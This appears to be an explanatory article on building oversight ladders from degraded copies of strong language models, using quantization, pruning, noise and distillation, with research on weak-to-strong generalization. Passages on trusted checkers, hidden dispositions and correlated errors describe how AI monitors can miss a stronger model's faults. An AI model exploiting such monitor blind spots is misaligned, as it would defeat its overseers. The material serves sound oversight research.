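# Artificially degraded models as stand-ins for weaker models in AI oversight

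## Oversight ladders and the ways to make a model weaker

An oversight ladder is a chain of AI models in which each one supervises or checks the next, somewhat stronger one. The bottom rung is a supervisor that people already trust, either a person or a fairly weak model. The top rung is a model too capable for that supervisor to check alone, and the models in between are called intermediate overseers. AI safety researchers have proposed such ladders for supervising systems that outperform human experts.

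A ladder needs models of the right strengths, and these don't always exist. One way to make a missing model is to damage a copy of a strong one by rounding the numbers inside it, deleting some of them or adding noise. Another is to train a smaller model to imitate the strong model's outputs. It is far from obvious that a model made in either way behaves like one that is weak because it has fewer parameters or had less training. The two might get the same test score but fail on different questions.

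### Why a weaker model would supervise a stronger one

Most training methods assume a supervisor who can tell a good output from a bad one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to turn a language model into an assistant, people rate the model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. This stops working when the raters can't judge the answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, where human raters couldn't reliably tell whether the code is safe to run. The general problem is usually called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs.

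Developers use weak overseers partly out of necessity and partly to save money. Even where people can check an action with enough help, checking every action would cost too much. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), therefore assigns much of the work to cheaper AI systems, which act as judges during training and as monitors once the model is in use. Cheap judges are usually weaker than the systems they oversee.

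Developers can respond to a weak supervisor in two broad ways. They can strengthen the supervisor, for instance by having two copies of a model argue opposite sides in front of it, or they can accept imperfect labels and try to train the strong model to generalize correctly from them. *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Ansh) treats these as halves of one research programme. A ladder can use either approach at each step, and contributes by keeping the steps small. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) studies one version, nested scalable oversight, in which each model that passes oversight becomes the trusted overseer of the next.

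### The bootstrapping experiment

The best-known early test of a ladder comes from Burns and colleagues, who were then at OpenAI. They had no superhuman model to supervise, so they moved the whole problem down: a small model played the human and a large model played the superhuman system. First they trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Then they trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included. Finally they trained the same large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

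PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling score − supervisor's score)

The PGR is 0.5 if the small supervisor scores 60%, the large student scores 70%, and the ceiling is 80%. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the margin varied widely. On 22 language classification tasks, GPT-4 with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered around half of the performance gap. On reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, students usually recovered about a tenth. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when they were close in size to their supervisors, but close to none when the sizes were far apart.

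A ladder is supposed to fix that last pattern, and Burns and colleagues tried one on the chess puzzles. The smallest model labelled 50,000 puzzles to train a somewhat larger one, which then labelled a fresh 50,000 for the next, and so on through two intermediate sizes to the largest model in the sequence. With a single large jump, accuracy had flattened out as the gap between supervisor and student grew, but with the intermediate models it kept rising, and the largest students gained most. In preliminary runs, the ladder helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues suggest this is because a larger gap hadn't been hurting performance in those two settings. They concluded that naive bootstrapping would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

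In a more recent chain, also on chess puzzles, the quality of the labels mattered more than the number of steps. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, started with a Qwen3 model of 0.6 billion parameters and used each trained student as the teacher of the next, ending at 14 billion. With unfiltered labels, the final student solved 39.1% of the puzzles, against 38.1% when the smallest model taught it directly. They then added a filter, a small network that uses the teacher's internal state to predict whether its label is right, and kept only the labels with the highest scores. The filter itself has to be trained on some puzzles with known answers. With filtered labels, the final student solved 44.1% when the smallest model taught it directly and 48.2% at the end of the chain, compared with 40.0% when it was trained on the same number of correct labels.

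All of these intermediate overseers were existing smaller models from a model family, each trained independently. Neither experiment replaced them with degraded copies of the large model. If so much depends on which labels an overseer gets wrong, replacing one kind of weak model with another just because their average scores match would be risky.

### Why damage a copy instead

The simplest reason to weaken a model artificially is that a model of the right strength may not exist. Qwen3 comes in many sizes, including 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, but there are still gaps between them. A developer with one very strong model and one much weaker one has nothing in between.

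Training a new model to fill the gap takes far more computation than degrading an existing one. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and Hoefler (2022) rounded the weights of a 175-billion-parameter model in about four GPU hours. Pruning and distillation take more computation than rounding because they usually involve further training, but they still take less than training from scratch. In *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026), a 1.8-billion-parameter model made by pruning and distillation did better on most benchmarks than a model of the same size trained from scratch, and took roughly 4.5 times less computation to produce.

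Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the limits of this saving in *Small LLMs*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens (word fragments), removed half of its parameters by several methods, and retrained the remainder on 50 billion more. The pruned models always scored higher than models of the same shape that started from random values and were trained on only the 50 billion tokens. For one method that deletes individual parameters, average accuracy was 68.1% against 61.6%. When the fresh models were trained on all 250 billion tokens, that method kept a small lead (68.1% to 67.2%), while a method that removes whole layers fell behind (64.4% to 66.2%). The advantage of pruning also shrank as more parameters were removed, and disappeared at about 81%. Pruning is therefore worthwhile for someone who already has the large model, as anyone building a ladder beneath it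 does.

Researchers can also choose how much to damage a model. In *Weaken to Strengthen*, Wu, Han and Cai (2026) made weaker partners for models that had no suitable one by rounding or pruning each model's own weights. They used the damaged copy for training rather than oversight, teaching the original to favour the words whose probability had dropped in the copy. One 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 56.0% on a hard mathematics competition when its copy was rounded to 8 bits per weight, 68.3% at 3 bits and 49.9% at 2 bits. They think mild damage leaves too little difference between the two models, while heavy damage leaves mostly noise. These scores don't measure how weak each copy was, but they suggest that the useful range of damage is narrow.

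People want weaker models for at least three different jobs, and much confusion comes from running these together.

- As a research proxy, the weak model plays a human supervisor in an experiment, as in Burns and colleagues. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) likewise has weaker language models judge debates between stronger ones. It also describes earlier work that handicapped the judge in another way, by letting it see only short quotes from the text under debate.
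- As an intermediate training supervisor, the weak model produces labels or ratings that shape the next model up. Its errors can end up inside another system.
- As a trusted checker, the weak model watches a stronger one at work and raises an alarm. Here people want a trusted model, one they are confident is not strategically hiding bad intentions, usually because they judge it too weak to do so.

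The essay *is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique* notes that people also confuse two uses of the weak-to-strong set-up, as a model of the oversight problem and as a method for solving it. The same distinction matters for degraded models. A crude imitation of a weak supervisor could be good enough for a laboratory study but useless for overseeing a model in practice.

### Rounding the weights

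A language model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights or parameters. Quantization stores each number with fewer bits, which rounds it to one of a few allowed values.

If a group of weights runs from −0.30 to 0.45 and each weight is stored in 4 bits, it can take one of 16 values. Sixteen evenly spaced values have 15 gaps between them, so the step is 0.75 / 15 = 0.05, and the allowed values are −0.30, −0.25, −0.20 and so on up to 0.45. Each weight is rounded to the nearest allowed value, so 0.12 becomes 0.10, and no weight moves by more than half a step, 0.025. With 2 bits there are only four values, −0.30, −0.05, 0.20 and 0.45, and 0.12 becomes 0.20. The model then runs as before with the rounded weights.

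The size of the group matters as much as the number of bits. If a single weight of 3.00 joined the group above, the 4-bit step would grow from 0.05 to 0.22, and all the ordinary weights would be rounded more coarsely because of one outlier. Practical formats therefore give each small block of weights its own step. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) describes a simple 4-bit format that stores each block of 32 weights as whole numbers from −8 to 7 and one shared scale, then multiplies each number by the scale to get the weights back.

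Three names turn up constantly in the literature:

- GPTQ rounds the weights column by column and adjusts the columns still to come so that they compensate for the error so far.
- AWQ looks at the signals that pass through the network to find the weights that matter most, and scales those up before rounding so that they lose less.
- GGUF is a file format for quantized models, popular with people who run models on their own computers through the program llama.cpp.

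The first two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, are designed to do as little harm to the model as possible. *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025), a survey, explains that GPTQ estimates how sensitive the output is to each change and spreads the correction accordingly. In *AWQ* (2023), enlarging the most important 1% of channels before rounding to 3 bits cut perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 23.54 to 11.92. Frantar and colleagues report negligible loss of accuracy at 3 or 4 bits, so such a copy would be cheaper to run but hardly weak enough to serve as a lower rung on an oversight ladder.

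It also means that "a 3-bit copy" can refer to quite different models. When Wu and colleagues trained a model against its own 3-bit copy, its score on a mathematics test rose from 73.4% to 75.4% if the copy was made by plain rounding, but fell to 72.0% if it was made with GPTQ. Models in the same GGUF format can also differ in accuracy. *GSQ* (2026) started from public GGUF checkpoints and improved their accuracy without changing the format. *Llamas on the Web* (2026) points out that the designers of some of the most common GGUF formats never explained the reasoning behind them. Anyone who downloads a quantized model as a stand-in for a weaker one may therefore not know exactly how it was quantized.

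### Deleting weights

Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes whole parts of the network. The simplest rule chooses weights by size. Wu and colleagues divide the weights into groups of 128, find the largest in each group (ignoring signs), and set to zero every weight at or below a chosen fraction of that size, one sixth by default. In a group whose largest weight is 0.45, the cut-off is 0.075, so a weight of 0.12 stays and a weight of 0.05 becomes zero. They then scale up the remaining weights in each row to restore the row's original overall size, because otherwise the signals through the network would fade.

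Small weights can still matter if large signals pass through them. Wanda accounts for this by multiplying each weight by the typical size of its input before ranking the weights for deletion. SparseGPT chooses deletions that let each layer reproduce its original output as closely as possible. Both methods set individual weights to zero without changing the network's shape. Structured pruning removes entire layers, or channels within layers, and leaves a smaller network. When the same fraction of weights is removed, deleting them individually preserves more of the original's performance.

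Heavy structured pruning usually needs retraining afterwards, which blurs the line between a degraded copy and a new model. Strictly, a degraded copy contains only the original's own weights after the damage, so a model that has lost half its layers and then been trained on 50 billion tokens of text is partly new. Xu and colleagues found that the head start disappears at about 81%, which hints at how little useful inheritance can survive a deep enough cut, at least as measured by test scores.

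### Noise and dropout

A third way to damage a model is to add a random number to each weight, or to each signal as it passes through the network. The numbers usually come from a bell curve centred on zero, and a wider curve adds more noise. The width is set relative to how much the weights or signals normally vary, so that "10% noise" means the same thing throughout the network. Noise in the weights can stay fixed, which gives a single weaker model, but if the noise is redrawn each time, the same question can get different answers.

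Dropout switches off random signals in a network, whereas noise alters them. Engineers normally use it during training to keep the network from relying too much on any single unit. If they leave it on after training, each run uses a different random subset of the model's units.

The most explicit claims about these methods come from work on image generators, where a bad version of a model can help steer the good one. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) claims that a model under dropout is guaranteed to have the full model's limitations in exaggerated form, because the two share every weight. If that carried over to language models, dropout would be a clean way to adjust a model's strength. "Guaranteed" is a strong word, though, and the kind of damage seems to matter as well as the amount. The same paper reports that guiding a model degraded by noisy input with one degraded by dropout didn't work.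 *DreOPD* (2026), also on images, warns that random noise may disrupt the structure of what a model generates, and that rounding weights to 4 bits may disturb its internal representations so much that the result no longer belongs to the same family of models.

### Training a student on the original's outputs

Distillation leaves the original model unchanged and trains a second, usually smaller model, called the student, to imitate it. Given the text "The capital of Australia is", the original might put 80% of its probability on "Canberra" and 15% on "Sydney". The student produces its own probabilities for the same text, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the difference between the two sets, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is repeated over billions or trillions of tokens. Ordinary training would teach the student only that the next word was "Canberra", but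 distillation also teaches it how much probability the original gives to "Sydney", so it picks up some of the original's errors along with its knowledge.

Developers often combine this with pruning. Mistral made the models in *Ministral 3* (2026) from a single parent with 24 billion parameters. It cut the parent down to 14 billion parameters and trained the result to match the parent's probabilities, then repeated both steps to reach 8 billion and then 3 billion. Training the three models took between 1 and 3 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3. Because a company's small models may be closely related to its large ones, researchers who want to compare a degraded copy with an independently trained smaller model can't rely on size alone to choose the smaller model.

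### What a stand-in would have to match

Whether a weakened model is faithful depends on what it is meant to stand in for and in which respect, so the same model can pass one of the tests below and fail another.

- Average strength, and how it spreads over tasks (the capability profile). The 3-billion-parameter Ministral beats its 24-billion-parameter parent on a mathematics benchmark, 60.1% to 55.8%, and loses badly on trivia, 59.2% to 79.3%. Which of the two is "weaker" depends on the subject. A co-author of the weak-to-strong paper makes a similar point in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*: GPT-4 would beat anyone at a trivia quiz and lose to most educated people at arithmetic.
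- Mistakes. Two models that each get 70% right can be wrong about quite different things, and Burns and colleagues found that labels with equal error rates but different errors train very different students. When a degraded copy's answer to an item differs from the original's, that is a flip. An unchanged average can hide many of them.
- Confidence. A supervisor that knows when it is guessing is far more useful than one that doesn't. Calibration is the match between a model's stated or computed confidence and how often it is right.
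- Safety behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests or treating groups of people evenly. Damage could wear this away faster than general ability, or slower.
- Hidden dispositions. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, and ordinary tests may never create those conditions. If the original has a bad one, the question is whether it survives in the copy.
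- Independence from the original. Error correlation measures how far two models' mistakes fall on the same items, beyond what their error rates alone would produce. The dangerous case is false agreement, where both accept the same false claim.

A degraded copy can fail as a stand-in in two ways, so its faithfulness can't be measured on a single scale. One is that it resembles a smaller model too little. For example, it might lose arithmetic but keep a vocabulary and fluency that no small model has. An experiment that uses it as a proxy for a weak supervisor then studies a kind of weakness that may not occur anywhere else.

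A degraded copy can also resemble the original too much. Suppose the original is wrong about 10 claims in 100, and the copy checking it is wrong about 20. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on about 2 of the same claims, and the copy has a fair chance of catching the original's other 8 mistakes. If the copy repeats all 10 of the original's mistakes and adds 10 of its own, it catches nothing, even though it is still 80% accurate. The image researchers hope that a damaged model has the same faults as the full one, only worse, which would make it almost exactly like this second checker.

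Training a stronger student runs into the same difficulty. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines whether complementary knowledge, meaning things each model knows that the other doesn't, explains how a teacher with 70% accuracy can raise a student's accuracy from 60% to 75%. A teacher made by degrading the student may have little such knowledge to offer. Judging a degraded copy therefore requires comparing it with both the original and a smaller model, since it can pass one comparison and fail the other.

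## Average strength and the spread of abilities

The best reason to think a degraded copy could substitute for a smaller model comes from scaling laws, formulas that predict a language model's performance from its size and the amount of training text. In several of these formulas, storing weights with fewer bits has the same effect as having fewer weights. This equivalence holds fairly well for average performance, but the evidence for particular abilities is thinner and more mixed. If it held for every kind of task, a developer could look up which smaller model a copy matches and use the copy in its place.

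### Fewer bits as fewer parameters

Scaling laws usually predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. At each step the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of that probability. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a better model would have a lower one. The usual formula is

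L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers find the other values by fitting the formula to many training runs. The first term shrinks as the model grows, the second shrinks as the training data grow, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large both became.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added the number of bits to this formula. They trained 465 small models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits, and found that they could account for the precision of the weights by replacing N with an effective parameter count:

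N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

P is the number of bits per weight, and γ, which Kumar and colleagues put at about 2.67, measures how sensitive the weights are to rounding. At 4 bits, e^(−4/2.67) is about 0.22, so a model with 10 billion parameters should have roughly the loss of a full-precision model with 7.8 billion. At 3 bits it should match one with 6.7 billion, and at 2 bits one with 5.3 billion. These figures are approximate because the fitted curve also includes a small offset and the largest models in the study had only 1.7 billion parameters.

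The value of γ depends on the rounding format and the training set-up. Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, refitted the formula on models of up to 3.9 billion parameters and got 3.71 for evenly spaced values. With that value, the same 10-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would be equivalent to a 6.6-billion-parameter model. *Compression Scaling Laws* (2025) extends the idea to pruning by giving each type of compression its own multiplier. But as *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025) points out, researchers have to fit that multiplier separately for every type, so it mostly summarizes damage already measured.

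A bigger problem is that all these models were trained with the compression switched on, so their weights could adapt to it, while the weights of a degraded copy cannot.

### Rounding a finished model

For models trained at full precision and rounded afterwards, Kumar and colleagues found a different law. Rounding adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = C × (D^0.51 / N^0.34) × e^(−P/0.59)

With these numbers, removing one bit multiplies the penalty by about 5.4. A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on the same data, has less than half the penalty, while training on ten times as much data more than triples it. Past a certain point, therefore, extra training makes the rounded copy worse even though the original keeps improving.

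Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more text packs more information into the same weights, so the same disturbance destroys more of it. They also speculate that features learned late in training build on features learned early, so damage to the early ones would spread. They found the same pattern with GPTQ, AWQ and plain rounding. The effect hardly matters at 8 bits, but for models with far more than 1,000 training tokens per parameter, it becomes noticeable at around 5 bits and dominates below that. Many current models are in this range. Llama-3-8B, for example, was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, although around 20 would have made the best use of its training computation.

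After measuring a copy's loss, a developer can still convert the penalty into an equivalent model size. In Kumar and colleagues' fit, the size term A/N^α for a model with 220 million parameters is about 0.31. If rounding adds 0.10 to the loss, the copy matches an unrounded model with a size term of 0.41, or about 125 million parameters.

The developer can't judge a copy's strength by the number of bits and has to measure it. Rounding damage depends on how the original was trained, as well as on its size and training data. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) challenges the emphasis on data. In its experiments, the peak learning rate (the size of the largest training steps) and the schedule for lowering it affected rounding damage more than the length of training did. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, higher learning rates led to less damage even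 when the loss before rounding was the same. Two equally strong originals can therefore yield 3-bit copies of different strengths.

### When rounding shrinks a model

These laws describe training runs but don't explain them. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, offer a theory for a much simpler model, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. They treat integer and floating-point rounding separately. Integer formats space their allowed values evenly, so the typical error is the same for small and large numbers. Floating-point formats leave wider gaps between larger numbers, so the error grows in proportion to the number.

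Zhang and colleagues proved that both kinds add an error term to the loss and make the training data count for less, but only the integer kind reduces the effective number of parameters. Roughly, a fixed-size error can obscure the weakest signals in the data, so the parameters that would have captured them are wasted, whereas a proportional error shrinks with the signal. This fits Kumar and colleagues' results, which come mainly from integer formats, and later experiments in which floating-point training added an error term but didn't seem to reduce the model's effective size.

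Using fewer bits acts like using fewer parameters only in some number formats, at least for this learner. The theory covers training with rounded numbers, and nobody has shown that it also applies to rounding a language model after training. If it does, the choice of format could determine whether a degraded copy resembles a smaller model or a model of the same size trained on less data.

### From equal loss to equal abilities

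Even a perfect law for the loss would only match models' average strength. Maskey and colleagues provide a rough check on whether models matched this way also have similar abilities. They trained three models that take up about the same memory: 4 billion parameters at 16 bits, 12 billion at 4 bits and 31 billion at 1 bit. Their formula gives the 4-bit model an effective size of about 8.7 billion parameters and the 1-bit model about 9.7 billion, so the two should be nearly equal in strength. They score about the same on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge (50.9% and 51.6%). But the 4-bit model does better on grade-school mathematics, 48.5% to 45.3%, and the 1-bit model does better at writing code from instructions, 42.7% to 36.0%.

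Some of this could be chance, because the coding test has only 164 problems. These models also trained with rounding, so they aren't degraded copies. Still, the effective size predicted the overall level well but couldn't have predicted the split.

*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) found a similar problem in trained models whose internal signals were rounded. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. With settings chosen for low perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B stayed within 0.02 of their full-precision scores on recall tests, but Qwen3-4B lost 0.10.

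### Pruned models beside smaller ones

*The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct comparison of damaged models with smaller ones. It examines whether the two kinds of weakness affect the same abilities, contrasting recall of facts learned in training with use of information supplied in the prompt.

To make the damaged models, Jin and colleagues pruned six models from the OPT, LLaMA and Pythia families, with up to 33 billion parameters. They mainly used SparseGPT and didn't retrain the models afterwards. Some test questions came with no supporting text, so the model had to recall the answer, while others came with a passage containing it. In a harder version, the passage contained an invented answer that contradicted the real one, and the model had to give the invented answer. In another test, the models were given 32 examples of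 number lists with labels and had to work out the rule that assigned the labels. The table shows how much of the network the researchers could remove before average accuracy over four of the models fell by more than 5% of its original value.

| Task | Weights removable |
|---|---|
| Trivia questions, no supporting text | 30% |
| Web questions, no supporting text | 40% |
| Trivia questions with a passage | 50% |
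| Search-engine questions with a passage | 60% |
| Questions with an invented answer in the passage | 70% |
| Learning a linear rule from examples | 60% |
| Learning a small neural network's rule | 60% |
| Learning a decision tree | 70% |

The smaller models came from the OPT family, all trained on the same number of tokens. Going from 30 billion parameters to 13 billion lowered accuracy by more than 5% on questions without supporting text. When the passage was supplied, a model with 6.7 billion parameters stayed within 5% of the largest model's accuracy. The ability to learn rules from examples held up about as well. Jin and colleagues had earlier found that pruned vision models behave much like smaller networks trained with similar settings, and here too abilities declined in the same order whether the model was pruned or smaller to begin with.

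Their explanation is that the number of parameters needed to store facts grows in proportion to the number of facts, while a small, general-purpose part of the network may be enough for learning from the prompt. If that is right, any method of reducing capacity should hurt factual memory first, which is encouraging for the use of degraded copies as stand-ins. It would also matter for oversight, because a checker that reads code or a document in its prompt might remain more useful than a trivia test would suggest.

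Other evidence supports this. *Bits and Memories* (2026) tested how well models could recite passages from their training data before and after quantization. At full precision, they got about 28 of 32 tokens right before the first mistake, but in a 4-bit format they got only about 12. Their general ability to predict text fell much less. *CoCurve* (2026) compares two independently trained models, Mistral-7B and Mistral-Small-24B. The smaller model trails by 8.2 points on knowledge but only by 4.0 on commonsense and reading.

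It is unclear how close the match is. OPT has no model between 13 and 30 billion parameters, so fact recall in smaller models could start to suffer at any size reduction up to 57%. One pruned OPT-30B also became 9.7% more accurate on the questions with invented answers, perhaps because it had less factual memory to interfere. A smaller model would not be expected to improve in this way. Jin and colleagues showed that the two kinds of model lose abilities in the same order, but not that they lose them in the same proportions. They never paired a pruned model with a smaller one of the same average accuracy, which is the comparison needed for building a ladder of models.

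### What quantization takes first

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined quantization in more detail in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*. They quantized ten models from five families, using 76 combinations of method and bit width, and tested them on 11 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks into commonsense (such as picking the likely continuation of an everyday scene), knowledge (trivia and MMLU) and reasoning (mainly mathematics and harder science questions).

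They report how much of the original's above-chance score each copy keeps. If the original scores 65% on a four-choice test and the copy scores 45%, the copy keeps (45 − 25) / (65 − 25) = 50%. The results for Qwen3 models rounded with GPTQ, in per cent, show how much depends on the size of the original:

| Bits and tasks | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, all tasks | 100.7 | 100.8 | 100.1 | 100.2 | 100.1 |
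| 4 bits, all tasks | 70.8 | 80.7 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 98.1 |
| 3 bits, all tasks | 30.6 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 81.2 | 87.9 |
| 3 bits, commonsense | 55.3 | 70.2 | 85.2 | 89.5 | 93.7 |
| 3 bits, knowledge | 15.5 | 39.0 | 66.3 | 77.4 | 83.6 |
| 3 bits, reasoning | 20.9 | 23.5 | 65.7 | 76.5 | 86.4 |
| 2 bits, all tasks | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

Knowledge and reasoning decline first, at 3 bits, while commonsense declines less. At 2 bits, models of every size lose almost all their ability. A strong original may be a poor source for a range of weaker copies, because the 14-billion-parameter model barely weakens at 4 bits, loses about an eighth of its score at 3 and collapses at 2.

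The quantization method matters as much as the size. At 3 bits, Llama-3-8B kept 39.3% of its original score with plain rounding, 67.5% with GPTQ, 73.4% with AWQ, and 88.5% with SpQR, which stores the most sensitive weights at higher precision. The method also changes the capability profile. At 3 bits, Qwen2.5-7B kept 83.9% of its overall score with AWQ and 82.3% with GPTQ, but on reasoning it kept 80.1% with AWQ and only 73.3% with GPTQ. Since two copies of one model can have almost the same average but different weaknesses, a matching average can't show that a degraded copy has the same profile as a separately trained model.

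Zhou and colleagues traced some of this unevenness to the network's internal signals. The rounding errors in the weights are the same for every task, but different tasks produce different signals, and an error does the most harm when a strong signal passes through it. Grade-school mathematics suffered most from this overlap among the three tasks they examined this way. Small models also tend to amplify the errors in their middle layers, whereas large ones mostly pass them on unchanged or dampen them slightly. These effects have no obvious counterpart in a model that is weak because it is small, since its weights were not altered after training and its weaknesses come from what it did not learn.

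Finer-grained tests suggest that compression can affect abilities differently even within the same broad group. In *ACE-Compression*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested more than 35 compressed models, most either rounded to 4 bits or pruned by removing half their weights. Broad academic knowledge survived better than obscure facts about particular characters. Compressed models could often still follow each instruction in a prompt but failed more often to satisfy all of them at once. Pruning generally did more damage than 4-bit rounding. An overseer that has to check an answer against a list of requirements might be weaker than its scores on single instructions suggest.

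The order in which abilities decline isn't fixed either. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, measured mathematics, code and multi-step question answering in twelve public models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They removed 30% of the weights in one test and rounded the weights to 4 bits in another. The ability that declined most differed between model families, and the size of the decline varied a hundredfold between models at the same setting. They measured the loss on reference answers rather than the share of correct answers, so their results aren't directly comparable with those of Zhou and colleagues.

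In *Smaller = Weaker?*, Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) reworded programming problems without changing their meaning and measured how much the performance of code-writing models dropped. The quantized model held up better than its original in 51.6% of the comparisons and worse in 42.9%. The difference is modest, but it goes against the idea that quantization makes a model uniformly worse.

### Where the damage becomes abrupt

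A smaller model can be trained at almost any size, but damage is harder to control because it tends to set in suddenly. Cheng and colleagues describe the response to rounding as a threshold. When they rounded a controlled set of small Pythia models, using one step size for each row of weights, losses were small at 4 bits and above and large at 3. With pruning, the loss rose steeply once more than about 20% of the weights were gone. They pruned by deleting the smallest weights, a crude rule that probably explains why damage set in earlier than in Jin and colleagues' experiments.

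The useful range for making a weaker overseer by rounding is mostly between 4 and 2 bits, and 3 is the only whole number in between. Developers can make finer adjustments by changing the rounding method, which gives intermediate strengths, or the number of weights that share a step size. Cheng and colleagues found that at 3 bits the damage grows with that number, so changing it shifts the threshold. But as the Qwen2.5-7B copies show, either adjustment can change the model's profile of abilities as well as its average strength.

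Predictions from one model don't transfer well to another. Cheng and colleagues fitted a simple curve for pruning damage in mathematics and code on the Pythia models. The same shape worked for OLMo-2, a different family, but only after they refitted its constants. With the Pythia constants, the predictions were off by between 0.4 and 1.9 in loss per token. In the earlier example, a far smaller difference of 0.10 made a 220-million-parameter model equivalent to one with 125 million. Anyone who wants a degraded copy of a given strength therefore has to make several and test them.

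### Matching a copy to a smaller model

Ordinary compression leaves a large model stronger than the next smaller model in its family. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier result in which GPTQ at 3 bits lowered Llama-3.1-70B from 79.0% to 77.0% on five benchmarks, still above the 73.7% of the uncompressed 8-billion-parameter model. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) reports that a 9-billion-parameter model scored 80.0% at 4 bits and 81.3% at 16 bits, and that the 4-bit version also beat a 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. In *CoCurve*, a version of Mistral-Small-24B that had been pruned by 20%, repaired and quantized averaged 1.7 points more than Mistral-7B and scored higher in every group of tasks.

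That last pair nearly matches on accuracy, but the repair step makes the pruned model more than a degraded copy, and the two originals are different designs rather than two sizes of one model. Xu and colleagues also retrained their pruned models before comparing them with freshly trained ones. No published study appears to have taken a degraded copy without retraining, found an independently trained model with the same average score, and compared the two ability by ability. The experiment would need fairly few resources. Its absence is the main reason the case for faithfulness still rests on the order of decline.

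*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) hints at how such a pair might differ. It measures the share of programming tasks that a model solves at least once in 50 attempts. Quantization mostly left this share intact, while moving to a smaller model could reduce it, most clearly on the LiveCodeBench benchmark. A quantized copy may therefore still find correct solutions, but less reliably. Ning and colleagues saw something similar with compressed models that failed on the first attempt but succeeded within 100. If this holds when the copy and the small model score equally on a single attempt, the copy will be stronger when it can try repeatedly. In an experiment that uses the copy as a proxy for a weak supervisor, that extra strength could make oversight look easier than it is.

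A single score is therefore enough to place a copy roughly on a ladder, provided the score was measured on that copy and the damage stops short of the threshold. But it is a poor guide to what the copy can do. Separate scores for factual knowledge, reasoning and work with material in the prompt would be much more informative, and developers could choose the bit width and method to match a smaller model on all of them. Even then, the copy and the smaller model could get different questions wrong within each group.

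## Equal accuracy with different mistakes

Which questions an overseer gets wrong can matter as much as how many, especially when a stronger model (the student) learns from its labels. Suppose an overseer labels 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 200 wrong. If the mistakes are random, about 80% of the labels are right within any large group of similar questions, so the pattern that fits the labels best is usually the correct one. With enough examples, the student can get nearly everything right. If the overseer instead gets the 200 longest questions wrong, the labels also contain the pattern "give the opposite answer when the question is long". A student that fits the labels closely will learn that pattern too and end up with about 80% accuracy.

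### Six sets of labels with the same error rate

Burns and colleagues tested this in an appendix to their weak-to-strong paper. They used their language classification datasets, which cover ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and other subjects, all converted into two-way choices. For each dataset, they compared a real weak model's labels with five synthetic sets, each made by flipping just enough of the correct labels to match the weak model's error rate.

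| Label set | Items with wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Weak model | Those that a small trained model got wrong |
| Random | A random selection |
| Longest prompts | Those with the most characters |
| Shortest prompts | Those with the fewest characters |
| Strong model unsure | Those on which a strong model, trained on correct answers, was least confident |
| Strong model confidently right | Those that the same strong model got right with the most confidence |

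All six sets were equally accurate, but Burns and colleagues found that the students' generalization "can vary wildly" between them. They also found that the benefit of methods meant to improve on plain training varied between sets. They describe random noise as a trivial way to get good results and say it has little in common with the errors human supervisors would make.

The course of training differed too. On three of the datasets, the researchers tracked how often the student agreed with its supervisor's labels. With labels from the weak model, the student often generalized well at first and then started to learn the supervisor's errors. Adding a training term that favours confident predictions reduced this overfitting. When the longest prompts had the wrong labels, the student learned the errors much sooner. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training, because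 they learned the signal in the labels but not the errors. A researcher who used random errors to decide how long to train would therefore probably train too long on a real supervisor's labels.

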